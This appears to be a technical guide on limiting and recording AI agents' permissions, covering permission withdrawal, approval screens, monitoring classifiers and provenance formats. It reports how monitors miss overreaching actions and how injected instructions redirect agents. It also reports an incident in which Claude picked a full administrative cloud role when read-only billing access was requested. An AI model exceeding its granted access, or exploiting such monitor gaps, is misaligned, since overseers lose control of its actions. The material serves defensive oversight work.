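### Withdrawing a permission when its step ends

The sales agent needs the corrections file for one calculation in January. If it keeps access until the whole run finishes, or until next January, a later mistake or malicious instruction can lead it to misuse that access. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named after this problem and presents PORTICO, a system that removes a coding agent's temporary permissions when their purpose ends.

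A contract written before the task lists the files the agent starts with, the extra files it may request, the events that end each extra permission, and the actions it may never take. In the paper's example, an agent is adding a timeout setting to one source file and finds that it must also change a second file:

1. The agent requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for that file and that type of access.
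2. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
3. PORTICO runs the tests, and they pass. This ends the permission, and the handles disappear from the agent's list of options.
4. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO rejects it before anything happens.

Only an event from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO itself ran or an approval from an authenticated person, can end or extend a permission. The agent cannot do so by claiming that a step is finished. For the sales agent, a check of the January totals could serve as the trusted event, provided that the agent cannot edit the check.

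Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a permission after its step had ended, while the other version allowed all 10. In a separate test of out-of-date write permissions, PORTICO allowed none of the 6 forbidden changes, while the other version allowed all 6.

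This clean split is expected when only one system withdraws permissions. It shows that PORTICO's withdrawal works and did not prevent any tasks from being completed in this small comparison, but it doesn't estimate how often agents misuse old permissions in practice. Withdrawal also doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Grants will allow too much if the contract does, and a contract that allows too little will block legitimate work.

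### What approval rates show

Articles on agent security often cite a figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts. It comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic classifier. The post doesn't give the number of users or prompts, the period covered, or any breakdown by risk.

People usually approve the requests, but the figure does not show that they were wrong to do so or that they had not read the prompt. If 93 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will also approve 93%.

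Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

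Anthropic published this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask people fewer questions.

How carefully people review a request seems to depend on what they are asked to approve, too. In ordinary use, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Some of those rejections were probably about the plan's quality rather than safety. Still, a generated agent's full set of permissions is more like a plan than a single command, and a reviewer who sees it all at once may give it more thought.

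A classifier cannot fully replace a person. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permitting more than it did. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

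Delegation makes this harder because the parent agent's instruction appears as a user message to a classifier monitoring the subagent, so everything in it seems authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when the parent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said. In one incident at the company, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch. A ceiling on permissions would also have stopped the grant, without relying on the classifier.

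### What the approval screen should contain

The approver should see facts from the system that issues the permissions, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* recommends. An agent's own explanation may repeat a malicious instruction, so the screen should show it separately and mark it as unverified. For the January request, the screen could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| User's request | The employee's original words, including the later note about January |
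| Change | Adds reading the corrections file; limits writing to the January report |
| What the agent could then do | Read 4 files, write 1 report and use a calculator; no mail, web or shell |
| Who is asking | The sales report agent, on behalf of the named employee |
| Limits | Within the employee's own access and the company's ceiling |
| End | When the January totals pass their check, or on 31 January at the latest |
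| If refused | The agent stops and tells the employee that the corrections are missing |
| Version | The hash of the exact grant |

The third row helps the approver notice a bad combination, which can be easy to miss in a list of changes alone. If several grants would work, the screen should also show how they differ.

The system should group related requests. In an invented example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege*, an agent summarising public issues starts asking for access to private repositories one by one. With grouping, the owner sees a single request for 22 repositories, which looks far more suspicious than any one of the separate requests would.

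An approval should cover only the version the reviewer was shown and a stated number of uses. Shah and Kathrotia propose giving each approval an ID and counting how many times the agent has used it, so that a single approval does not become a standing permission. Claude Code users often create standing permissions for convenience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude Code run some shell commands without asking. Many of those rules covered a whole programming language, which can be used to run almost anything.

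### Who should approve

The employee who requested the agent knows what the job involves and can answer questions such as "Should this report go out by email?" They may not know what a shell can do, so someone with technical knowledge should review tools that run commands or reach the network.

Whoever is responsible for a set of data should approve access to it. The sales employee can confirm that a report needs payroll figures, but the payroll owner has to decide whether the agent may read them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* assigns the ceiling to the organisation's security staff. Requests to exceed it should go to them as policy changes, because an ordinary approver should not be able to make exceptions under pressure to finish a task.

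The generator and the agents it created should not approve grants, and neither should any other agent whose decision depends mainly on text they supply.

### When to review again

A new version of the generator can write a different grant for the same request. The team can keep a set of past requests, run them through the new version and compare each new grant with the approved one, as Progent compares rules. A person then needs to review only the grants that are broader than the approved ones. The same test is needed whenever the model, prompt or template changes. Noyan warns that a provider can update a hosted model without the customer's knowledge and so change how much the model grants, which is a reason to repeat the test on a schedule.

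When the task changes, the reviewer should start again from the new request, because adding permissions to the old grant would leave the agent with permissions it no longer needs.

An added tool may be risky when combined with what the agent already has, so the reviewer has to trace the paths from sensitive data again. The reviewer also has to do this when a connected server gains new functions, because the agent may receive them without any change to the agent's definition.

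Every permission should expire automatically on a set date, because a reminder alone leaves the access in place if nobody responds. At renewal, the approver should see which permissions the agent has used since the last review and ask about the rest.

Frequent temporary requests may mean that the permanent grant is too small. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* suggests proposing a permission for the permanent grant once the agent has needed it in a set share of recent tasks. The owner should still decide, since frequent use doesn't show that permanent access is safe. Small additions, each reasonable by itself, can also build up into a grant that nobody would have approved as a whole.

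### Fixed and adjustable limits

A fixed limit always treats the same request the same way, so a reviewer can test it once and explain it easily. But one limit has to suit every task the agent might do. A broad limit grants more authority than most tasks use, as Noyan's department ceilings did. If the limit is narrow, legitimate work fails or people face more approval prompts.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes adjusting the limit on an agent's permissions while it works. The agent always has a small set of baseline permissions and can borrow more, up to a maximum that its owner sets. Each borrowed permission expires, and every minute the agent holds one uses up part of a budget that refills slowly. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions. Subagents share their parent's budget, so creating more of them does not increase it.

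The price per minute depends on what the agent borrows and how close its session is to a forbidden combination:

cost = 1/(1 − φ) × Σ (power × repeat factor)

In the paper's example, power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The repeat factor starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. If the session has one of the three properties in a forbidden combination, the multiplier is 1.5. If it has two, the multiplier is 3, and the system always refuses to grant the third.

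Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, and now has to repair a public project. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because the power to change a public project adds a second property. An agent that reads first, asks for write permission only when it has a repair ready, and then gives up both permissions uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. The agent sees these rates in advance, so it can choose the plan that uses fewer units.

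These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond to the prices. An attacker could drain the budget to block legitimate work, or use the prices to find out which files are sensitive. A time limit also gives little protection against a leak that takes seconds. In the paper's simulated attack, the agent gained access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out, but the fixed ceiling stopped it from publishing their contents.

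The sales report agent does the same job every week, so a fixed grant with a temporary permission each January is enough. Adjustable limits are more useful for a general coding assistant, whose needs can change several times in an hour, but it would still need a fixed limit on actions that no one can undo.

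## What to record each time something is generated

An approval covers one exact version of a grant, so it is of little use later if nobody can tell which version was approved. Other generated artifacts have the same problem. If someone finds a wrong total in a sales report six months after it went out, investigators may have only the file and whatever the system saved when it wrote the file. The prompt, the model version and the state of the input files are easy to save when the report is generated, but often impossible to recover later.

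There are several formats for these records, but each leaves out something a reviewer needs, so it is best to decide which fields to record before choosing a format.

### The fields and the questions they answer

The last column below is an invented record for the report that the sales agent wrote on Monday 5 October 2026. By then the agent had the reduced grant that resulted from the removal tests.

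| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the artifact | Which exact file does this record describe? | `9c41…` |
| Hashes and versions of the inputs | What data went in? | The shops, online and wholesale spreadsheets, with a hash for each |
| Full prompt and template version | What text did the model receive, and which other artifacts share it? | The full text sent; task prompt version 4 |
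| Retrieved passages and access filter | What did a search return, and which documents could it search? | None, because the agent has no search tool |
| Model version and settings | Which model wrote this, and how had someone configured it? | The model name requested, the name returned, temperature 0 |
| Tools called | What did the agent do? | Read file 3 times, calculator 12 times, write file once |
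| Generator version | Which program produced it? | Agent definition version 2, on platform version 5.3 |
| Requesting person | Who asked for it? | Employee 217, through a Monday schedule |
| Parent record | Which earlier event led to this one? | The record for agent definition version 2 |
| Time | When did the run start and finish? | 07:00:04 to 07:02:31 UTC |

The software that runs the agent should fill in these fields, because the agent itself may leave out a file it read or name one it never opened. No single system is likely to hold all the information, though. The platform has the tool calls, the model vendor returns the model's name, and the login system identifies the person. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* describes the same situation in ordinary software builds, where a complete statement has to combine evidence from several systems.

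The prompt entry needs the template version and the full text the model received after the platform had filled in the template and added its own instructions. If a template is faulty, a reviewer can use the version to find every other artifact it may have affected.

The access filter is easy to leave out of the record. Many search systems use one to return only documents that the requesting user may open. If the record holds a confidential passage but not the filter, nobody can tell later whether the user had a right to see that passage or the filter failed.

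An empty field may mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it. The retrieved passages field in the sales report's record therefore contains "none" and a reason.

Each subagent needs its own record, as does each version of an agent that a generator patches after testing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a chain of records from the source data to the effects of an action, with one entry for every handoff between agents. Without those entries, a parent agent's message to its subagent can disappear when the session ends.

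### What to add for a generated agent

The record for a generated agent also needs its grant, the stated reason for each permission, and the approval.

The record should include the full list of what the agent can reach, as well as its definition file. Defaults change between product versions, so a short definition file may be impossible to interpret a year later. For credentials, the record should name the account and the access it gives, but never contain the password or token.

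Each reason should point to its source. "Needed for reporting" gives a reviewer nothing to check, whereas a pointer to a sentence in the employee's request does. These are the entries for version 2 of the sales report agent:

| Permission | Stated reason | Source of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 3 spreadsheets | The report summarises them | The employee's request |
| Write to the report's destination | The agent has to save the report | The employee's request |
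| Use a calculator | Totals were wrong in 7 of 20 runs without the shell, and correct in all 20 with a calculator | The reviewer's removal tests |

Reasons written by a language model need the same "unverified" mark here as on the approval screen, because the generator's stated reason for granting a permission may differ from what caused it to do so.

The approval entry should give the approver's name, the hash of the grant they saw, the approval date and the expiry date. In this example, the reviewer approved the grant with hash `52d7…` on 14 September 2026 for six months.

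The record for version 1 is also worth keeping, even though nobody uses that version any more. A reviewer needs the request, template version and list of documents in it to find out why the original agent had a mail tool.

### The sales report in the PROV model

A general vocabulary for such records already exists in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It uses three types:

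- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a prompt.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. One run of an agent is an activity.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People and organisations count as agents here, as well as software.

An entity has "fixed aspects", so a file that changes can be more than one entity. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which can be two entities in the model, the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge. This week's version of a sales spreadsheet and next week's are likewise separate entities, and you can tell them apart by their hashes.

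Seven core relations connect the three types. All seven appear in this account of the sales report:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Agent definition, version 1 | was generated by | The generator's run |
| The generator's run | used | The employee's request and the reporting template |
| The generator's run | was associated with | The generator |
| The generator | acted on behalf of | The employee |
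| Agent definition, version 2 | was derived from | Agent definition, version 1 |
| Agent definition, version 2 | was generated by | The reviewer's revision |
| The reviewer's revision | was associated with | The reviewer |
| Monday's run | was informed by | The reviewer's revision |
| Monday's run | used | The 3 spreadsheets and the task prompt |
| Monday's run | was associated with | The sales report agent, with definition version 2 as its plan |
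| The sales report agent | acted on behalf of | The employee |
| The report | was generated by | Monday's run |
| The report | was attributed to | The sales report agent |
| The report | was derived from | The 3 spreadsheets |

A reader can follow these links from the report back to Monday's run, the two versions of the definition and the employee's original request.

The generated agent's definition is an entity that the generator produced, while the running program is an agent responsible for the report. PROV handles this well because an agent can also be an entity with a history. The definition also serves as a plan, PROV's term for the steps an agent intends to follow during an activity. Plans are entities too, so they can have several versions.

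"Was informed by" links two activities when one used something the other produced, but it doesn't identify what that was. A record that used only this relation would omit the message between a main agent and its subagent, so the message should have its own entity.

The last row of the table needs more evidence than the others. W3C points out that a painter may mix some paint and never apply it to the canvas, so using something does not prove that the result came from it. The platform can detect that Monday's run opened three spreadsheets, but not whether each one affected the total. This is especially hard to judge for a language model, because any text it received might have influenced the output. A system can record "used" automatically, but it should add "was derived from" only when there is evidence, such as a check that the totals match the spreadsheets. Linking single figures or sentences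 to their sources, and keeping those links through later edits, requires additional methods.

PROV also has bundles, which group statements so that the group can have its own provenance, such as which system wrote the record.

Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, lists standard written forms for the model, including XML and a notation for human readers. But the model has no named fields for a prompt, a language model or a permission. Two teams could therefore describe the same run in ways their software cannot compare, unless they first agree on extra terms.

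### The same report as a build attestation

People who install software face a similar problem when they want to know which source code a finished program came from. A build system can record this in an attestation, which usually combines two formats. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines the outer part, which identifies the artifact and the kind of statement being made about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework for software builds, defines an inner part that describes how the artifact was produced.

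The sales report could have the attestation below. The angle brackets stand for the fixed identifiers that the two formats prescribe, and the hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement v1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "weekly-report.docx", "digest": { "sha256": "9c41…" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA provenance v1>",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "urn:example:agent-run:v1",
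      "externalParameters": {
        "task": "weekly-sales-report",
        "weekEnding": "2026-10-04"
      },
      "internalParameters": { "temperature": "0" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "shops.xlsx", "digest": { "sha256": "1f0a…" } },
        { "name": "online.xlsx", "digest": { "sha256": "b36e…" } },
        { "name": "wholesale.xlsx", "digest": { "sha256": "e852…" } },
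        { "name": "task prompt v4", "digest": { "sha256": "70cd…" } },
        { "name": "agent definition v2", "digest": { "sha256": "52d7…" } },
        { "name": "model", "uri": "urn:example:model:2026-08" }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "urn:example:agent-platform:5.3" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-0412",
        "startedOn": "2026-10-05T07:00:04Z",
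        "finishedOn": "2026-10-05T07:02:31Z",
        "exampleco_requestedBy": "employee-217"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "full prompts and responses", "digest": { "sha256": "a94b…" } },
        { "name": "tool call log", "digest": { "sha256": "3d18…" } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the report, which in-toto matches purely by its hash, so the attestation still applies if someone renames the file. If two runs produce identical files, their hashes are also identical, but other fields, such as the invocation ID and the start and finish times, distinguish the runs.

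The external parameters are values that a user or another outside party can set, while the platform sets the internal parameters. Resolved dependencies are everything the run fetched, and byproducts are other files that may help an investigation. The builder is the platform that ran the job and wrote the record, plus everyone and everything it relies on to do both honestly. Another layer around the statement holds the signature.

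SLSA has no standard field for the person who made the request, so the example adds one, using the naming pattern SLSA recommends for extensions. Software must ignore extensions it does not recognise, so a company that wants to reject reports without a named requester has to add that check itself.

The approval fits better in a separate in-toto statement, with the grant's hash as its subject, because the reviewer, not the platform, makes that claim. A team can use one of in-toto's ready-made statement types for common uses, or define its own if none is suitable.

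### Where the build format fits generation badly

SLSA provenance is meant to let people check that an artifact came from the expected process and to let others rebuild it, but both are harder with generated artifacts.

**Hosted models.** The model is the only dependency in the example without a hash. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can hash the model's files, but the customer of a hosted service has only the model's name, and the vendor may change what runs under that name. The attestation therefore identifies the three spreadsheets exactly, but its readers have to trust the vendor about which model read them.

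The same prompt can produce different text each time, so a second run will probably yield a report with a different hash even if nothing is wrong. A matching hash is good evidence that a software build was faithful, but a mismatch between two generated reports proves very little. The platform should therefore save the model's original responses. They suit the byproducts field, which SLSA reserves for files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce.

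**Natural-language inputs.** SLSA expects the recipient to check the external parameters and advises builders to keep them few and simple. A free-form request is harder to compare with an expected value than a date is, because two differently worded sentences can ask for the same thing and one added clause can change the task. For recurring work, a team can avoid most of this difficulty by storing the prompt as a versioned file and passing only the values that vary, as the example does with the date. That won't help with a one-off request to a generator.

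Natural language also makes parameters and dependencies harder to tell apart. SLSA's Build Level 3 requires the external parameters to be complete, meaning that outsiders have no other way to influence the build. A web page that an agent reads counts as a dependency, and the list of dependencies only has to be as complete as the builder can reasonably make it. But text on the page can redirect the agent just as a parameter would. The Level 3 condition would therefore be hard to meet for a generated agent with web access, and a reviewer should ask for a full list of what the agent read.

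SLSA also treats a missing field and an empty one as equivalent. The example has no entry for retrieved passages, but that alone does not show whether the agent ran no searches or the platform failed to log them. The record needs a separate field to state explicitly that the agent retrieved no passages.

### Linking code to the conversation behind it

Version-control systems record who changed each line of code, but not whether that person wrote it or accepted it from a model. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has proposed a format for recording this, *Agent Trace* (2026).

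An Agent Trace record lists files and ranges of lines within them. It can link each range to the conversation that produced it and to the model involved, and it classes the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the code revision, which the reader needs because the line numbers refer to it. An optional hash helps identify a range after someone moves it.

The format does not cover legal ownership, which training data influenced the model, or the quality of the code. It also does not specify where to store the records, so a team may keep them in local files, the version-control system or a database.

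The link to the conversation matters most because the prompts are there. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post in which the maker of the coding agent Devin announced its support for Agent Trace, argues that a link avoids burying the code in old prompts and helps keep personal data out of the trace. But the evidence stays with whoever hosts the conversation, and if the host deletes it, the record still shows that a model wrote lines 42 to 67 but no longer lets a reader find out why.

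Even the link is optional. The specification's smallest valid record contains a version, an ID, a time, a file path, a line range and the word "ai", but no model, conversation or revision. A company that asks a supplier for "Agent Trace records" should therefore specify which optional fields it needs.

The specification's examples use Murmur3 hashes, which are fast to compute but offer little protection against deliberate forgery. They are adequate for finding code that has moved, but a record that must serve as evidence should use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

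The format is still a request for comments, at version 0.1.0. Its schema accepts only two-part version numbers such as "1.0", but the specification's own examples give "0.1.0", so strict checking software would reject them. Cursor has not decided how to preserve records when developers merge branches or rewrite a project's history. It also leaves toolmakers to work out how to trace code written by an agent's script, though it suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs.

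Cognition named Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules, Amp, OpenCode and Git AI among the supporters of Agent Trace in January 2026. By April, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) saw early signs of adoption, with support in Cline and OpenCode and an implementation in Git AI. It placed Agent Trace in its "Assess" category and recommended that teams using coding agents look into it. None of this shows how many projects keep these records.

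Agent Trace can cover a generated agent whose definition is a file in the repository. The record would link the line that lists the agent's tools to the conversation in which someone asked for the agent. Agent Trace has no standard field for the reasons or the approval, but a team could put them in the general metadata field.

### Recording agents together with other steps

Many agents are one step in a longer process that also includes ordinary programs. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend PROV so that one graph can cover both. Their main additions are:

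- an **AI agent**, which is a kind of PROV agent
- an **agent tool**, meaning one execution of a tool
- a **model invocation**, which uses a prompt and a model and generates a response
- the **model**, with its name, provider, temperature and other settings.

The graph links each tool execution to the model invocations that informed it and attributes the responses to the agent. It can also record where each step ran and how much computing power it used.

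The researchers, at Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, designed a test around a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer, and a physics model predicts the effect of several possible settings for the next one. An agent using GPT-4o then picks a setting from the scored options. Since each choice affects the next, and a print may have thousands of layers, an early mistake can affect many later layers. The graph lets a user start from a surprising choice at layer 2 and retrieve the prompt, the response and the scores the agent was given.

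A developer captures these records by adding a short marker to each tool's code and sending calls to the model through a wrapper. Tools without the marker do not appear in the graph, so a reviewer should compare the marked tools with the agent's full list of tools.

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They do not report how often the system misses an event or how much it slows the work. Their implementation records only an agent's ID and name, although the model allows for more, such as the version of the agent's tools. For a generated agent whose definition changes every few weeks, an ID and a name would not show which permissions it had on a given day.

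### Using monitoring data

Many companies already collect data on how their software runs, often through OpenTelemetry, an open standard. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one timed operation. Spans from the same request can link to one another, so a subagent's work can appear under its parent's.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent and another for running it. The creation span can hold the agent's name, ID, description, version and model. It is meant mainly for agents on remote services, so a subagent that starts inside a local program may not produce a creation span.

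The span for running an agent records the model in detail, with separate fields for the model the program requested, such as "gpt-4", and the one that responded, such as "gpt-4-0613". It also has fields for the temperature, the token counts, the reason the model stopped and the seed, a number that makes a repeated result more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Recording the system prompt, messages and tool definitions is opt-in, and the conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data. With the default settings, a company could therefore see that a prompt was 1,200 tokens long but not read any of it. Even with message capture turned on, the software may filter or shorten the text.

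Search records can also be incomplete by default. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a search can identify the data source, but the query and the list of retrieved documents are opt-in. The suggested entry for each document is an ID and a relevance score. An ID is not enough to identify the retrieved text if someone later edits the document, so a provenance record should also include a hash or the passage itself. The search span also has no standard field for the access filter.

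Neither agent span has a field for the grant as a whole, the reason for a permission or the approval. The tool definitions cover part of the grant, but not file paths or credentials.

Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of spans to save space, which is fine for measuring average speed. Provenance has to cover every artifact, so sampling has to be turned off for spans that record generation.

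The field names may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that the conventions have moved to a separate repository. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, the conventions there still have "Development" status. A team should record which version of the conventions it used with its data, or it may later misread its records.

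### What each format captures and omits

| Format | Captures | Omits or leaves optional |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Who or what produced each thing, what it used, and on whose behalf | Named fields for prompts, models, hashes, grants and approvals |
| in-toto with SLSA | The artifact's hash, parameters, inputs, platform and times | A standard place for the requester, the reasons or the approval; a hash for a hosted model |
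| Cursor's Agent Trace | Which lines of code came from a person or a model | The conversation link, model and code revision are optional; the prompt stays with the host |
| PROV-AGENT, by Souza and colleagues | Prompts, responses, model settings and tool executions, within the wider workflow | Standard fields for grants and approvals; its software records only the agent's ID and name |
| OpenTelemetry | The requested and actual model, settings, times and token counts | Prompts, tool definitions and retrieved documents are opt-in; no fields for the full grant, access filter or approval |

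A company can use more than one of these. For the sales report agent, OpenTelemetry could collect the model and tool data during the run, and the platform could then put the main facts and hashes into an in-toto attestation. PROV would help join those records to others when a question spans several systems. Agent Trace would add little because the agent writes reports, not code.

All five need an extra record of the reasons and approvals behind a grant. A short file in the company's own format is enough, as long as it contains the grant's hash and the other records point to it.

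### Full text or hashes

A hash can prove whether a copy of the prompt matches the original, but a reader cannot recover the prompt's text from it. If a record holds only hashes, a reader cannot use it to find out whether the employee ever mentioned email, unless the text has survived somewhere else.

There are good reasons not to record the full text everywhere. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires any software that captures prompts to let users turn this off, partly because of privacy and data volume. Prompts may contain customers' names, and monitoring data often goes to people who have no right to see those names.

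A hash may not hide short or predictable text. If a field contains one of 500 employee numbers, anyone with the hash can hash all 500 and see which one matches. The hash of such text therefore needs the same protection as the text itself.

A practical compromise is to keep the full prompt in a separate store with restricted access and put its hash in the record. Most people can then see that a prompt existed and follow the links, while an investigator with permission can read it. If the company later has to delete the text, the rest of the record remains. The retention policy determines how long each part is kept. Adding a hash of the conversation would also improve Agent Trace's links, because it would show whether someone had changed the conversation after the trace was written.

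The records are large partly because an agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. In this example, saving each message once and listing the hashes of the messages in each call takes about 4% of the space for text that saving every prompt in full would, and every prompt can still be rebuilt exactly.

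The hash should cover the exact text the model received. Changing even one space changes the hash, so if the platform tidies the text before saving it, the saved copy will not match and will look as though someone had altered it.

A hash is enough for an input if the original is stored where old versions are kept. The three sales spreadsheets need only hashes if the file store keeps every old version. If someone overwrites them each Monday, the hashes will show that the files have changed since the agent read them but cannot recover the old figures, so the platform should save a copy. Web pages nearly always need a saved copy, because their owners can change them at any time. The employee's request and the reasons for each permission are short, and a reviewer will want to read them, so the full text is worth keeping.

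## Linking each part of an output to its sources through later edits

The record for Monday's sales report lists three spreadsheets, 12 calculator calls and one finished file. If the wholesale total is wrong, the record shows that the agent opened the wholesale spreadsheet, but not which cells it added up or which calculator call produced the total. To find that out, an investigator needs links from single figures, sentences or lines of code:

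| Statement in the report | Source | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale sales were £61,400 | `wholesale.xlsx`, cells D2 to D38, hash `e852…` | Calculator call 9 |
| Total sales were £184,900 | The totals for shops, online and wholesale | Calculator call 12 |
| Wholesale had a quiet week | None recorded | Written by the model |

The last entry is useful too, because it tells the reader that nothing on file supports the remark.

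Code histories can also omit steps that produced the final code. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) publishes the full history of a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote without any human code. The user gave 678 instructions, but the code history has only 210 commits (saved sets of changes). Some instructions were questions that changed nothing, but 46% of the instructions contained two or more requests. Tests caught an error before the commit 14.3% of the times Claude generated code, so those errors appear only in the session logs.

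A coarse history also makes mistakes harder to undo. For *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers who use AI assistants. When a new prompt went wrong, the developers often had to discard everything generated since the last commit, including working code.

### Stable keys for pieces of code

Line numbers make poor links because one new line at the top of a file changes the number of every line below it. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that gives each piece of code a key instead, and unchanged pieces keep their keys. Sorting the keys puts the pieces in file order. The first piece gets the key `V` and the next gets `k`. If the agent later inserts a piece between them, it gets `c`, which sorts between `V` and `k`. If no single character fits between two keys, the new key is longer, so a piece between `0`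 and `1` gets `0V`.

The agent writes a program, tests it and repairs it, for up to six rounds. Whenever a repair changes a piece of code, the database stores the failed test, the round, the failure message and, separately, the model's explanation. The old version stays in the database, marked as disabled, and the new version points back to it. The same pointer preserves the history of code that moves. A reviewer can therefore rebuild the program as it stood after any round.

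Alssadi and colleagues tested this on short, single-file Python tasks. In the 20 runs that finished with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 20.7% of the pieces had a repair history, and the history took up 557% as much space as the code. That figure depends mainly on how much the model writes. Gemini wrote long diagnoses, while the overhead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 22–28%. The average database was only 46.8 KB because the programs were tiny.

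Storage can still grow unexpectedly. With two other models, the average database was 54.2 KB, excluding one of 5,672 KB that the researchers treated as an anomaly. Including it raises the average to about 241 KB.

The history covers only repairs. A piece of code with no history is unchanged from the first version, but the database does not link it to a particular sentence in the request. A model writes the tests and sometimes gives an incorrect expected answer, so a link to a failed test explains why the code changed but does not show that the change was right.

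### Assigning code to a planned subgoal

*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) creates the links before any code exists. A planner divides the task into subgoals and gives each one a fixed ID and a contract that states its inputs, outputs and conditions. Every registered unit of code belongs to exactly one subgoal, and its test results and repairs carry that subgoal's ID.

In the paper's example, one subgoal is to track the days that a seven-day travel pass covers. A check shows that the code drops day 1 too early. The system rewrites only the code for that subgoal, then reruns all the checks. If the results do not improve, it restores the old version.

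Huang and colleagues audited the records of 200 programming tasks. On average, 97.25% of a task's final records for its lowest-level subgoals had all four required fields: code, contract, provenance and check results. This figure measures only whether the fields were filled in, so a record with the wrong source still counts as complete. Fifteen of the 200 task plans failed a structural check, which looks for faults such as broken references.

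The researchers then put one fault into each of 100 working programs, to see whether the links led to it:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| The system selected a region to repair | 93 |
| The region included the subgoal with the fault | 88 |
| The system declined to select a region | 7 |
| The repaired program passed the hidden tests | 85 |

The links usually led to the right place, but they did not produce more successful repairs. Two other systems, MapCoder and CodeSim, repaired 86 and 87 programs respectively. Reviewers benefit by getting a record of which code the system was allowed to change, and on what evidence.

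Because each unit has a single owner, the record can list only one subgoal for a loop that serves two, so someone investigating the other subgoal may miss the loop. The tests covered fairly small Python programs, and larger projects with many connected files would probably have more shared code.

### Linking statements in a document

Documents have no functions to attach an ID to, so the first step is to split the text into single statements. *ReqGenX* (Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026) does this with software requirements specifications, which describe what a program must do.

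One specification says that a product uses the Qt graphics library and must run on every operating system that Qt supports. ReqGenX splits this into two statements, called atoms. It turns the first into a note about the product's context and the second into a quality requirement. Each has an ID that links it through its atom to the section of the original document it came from.

The atoms were mostly faithful to their sources. Typical median scores for how well a source supports a statement were between 0.96 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they covered only 35.6–93.5% of the source text, depending on the document and the model. Some of the missing text was repetition that the system deliberately removed.

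A reviewer who only follows links back from the output will miss omissions, because missing text has no link. The reviewer also has to start from the source and check which parts have no link to the output. In the sales report, for instance, every figure could have a correct link even though the agent had skipped the last ten rows of a spreadsheet.

### Where links break

Later work on an artifact can break its links in several ways:

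| Event | How the break shows | How to repair or mark it |
|---|---|---|
| A person edits generated text | The passage still has an AI label after a major rewrite, or has lost it after a trivial change | Keep the old link, add the editor and mark the passage "mixed" |
| A tool reformats the code | One commit appears to be the origin of hundreds of lines | Commit formatting separately and skip those commits when tracing |
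| Code moves to another file | The code seems to begin on the day of the move | Match it to text deleted in the same change and link the two |
| A merge squashes several commits into one | One commit covers several conversations, and older links lead to commits outside the main branch | Copy the links to the new commit before deleting the branch |
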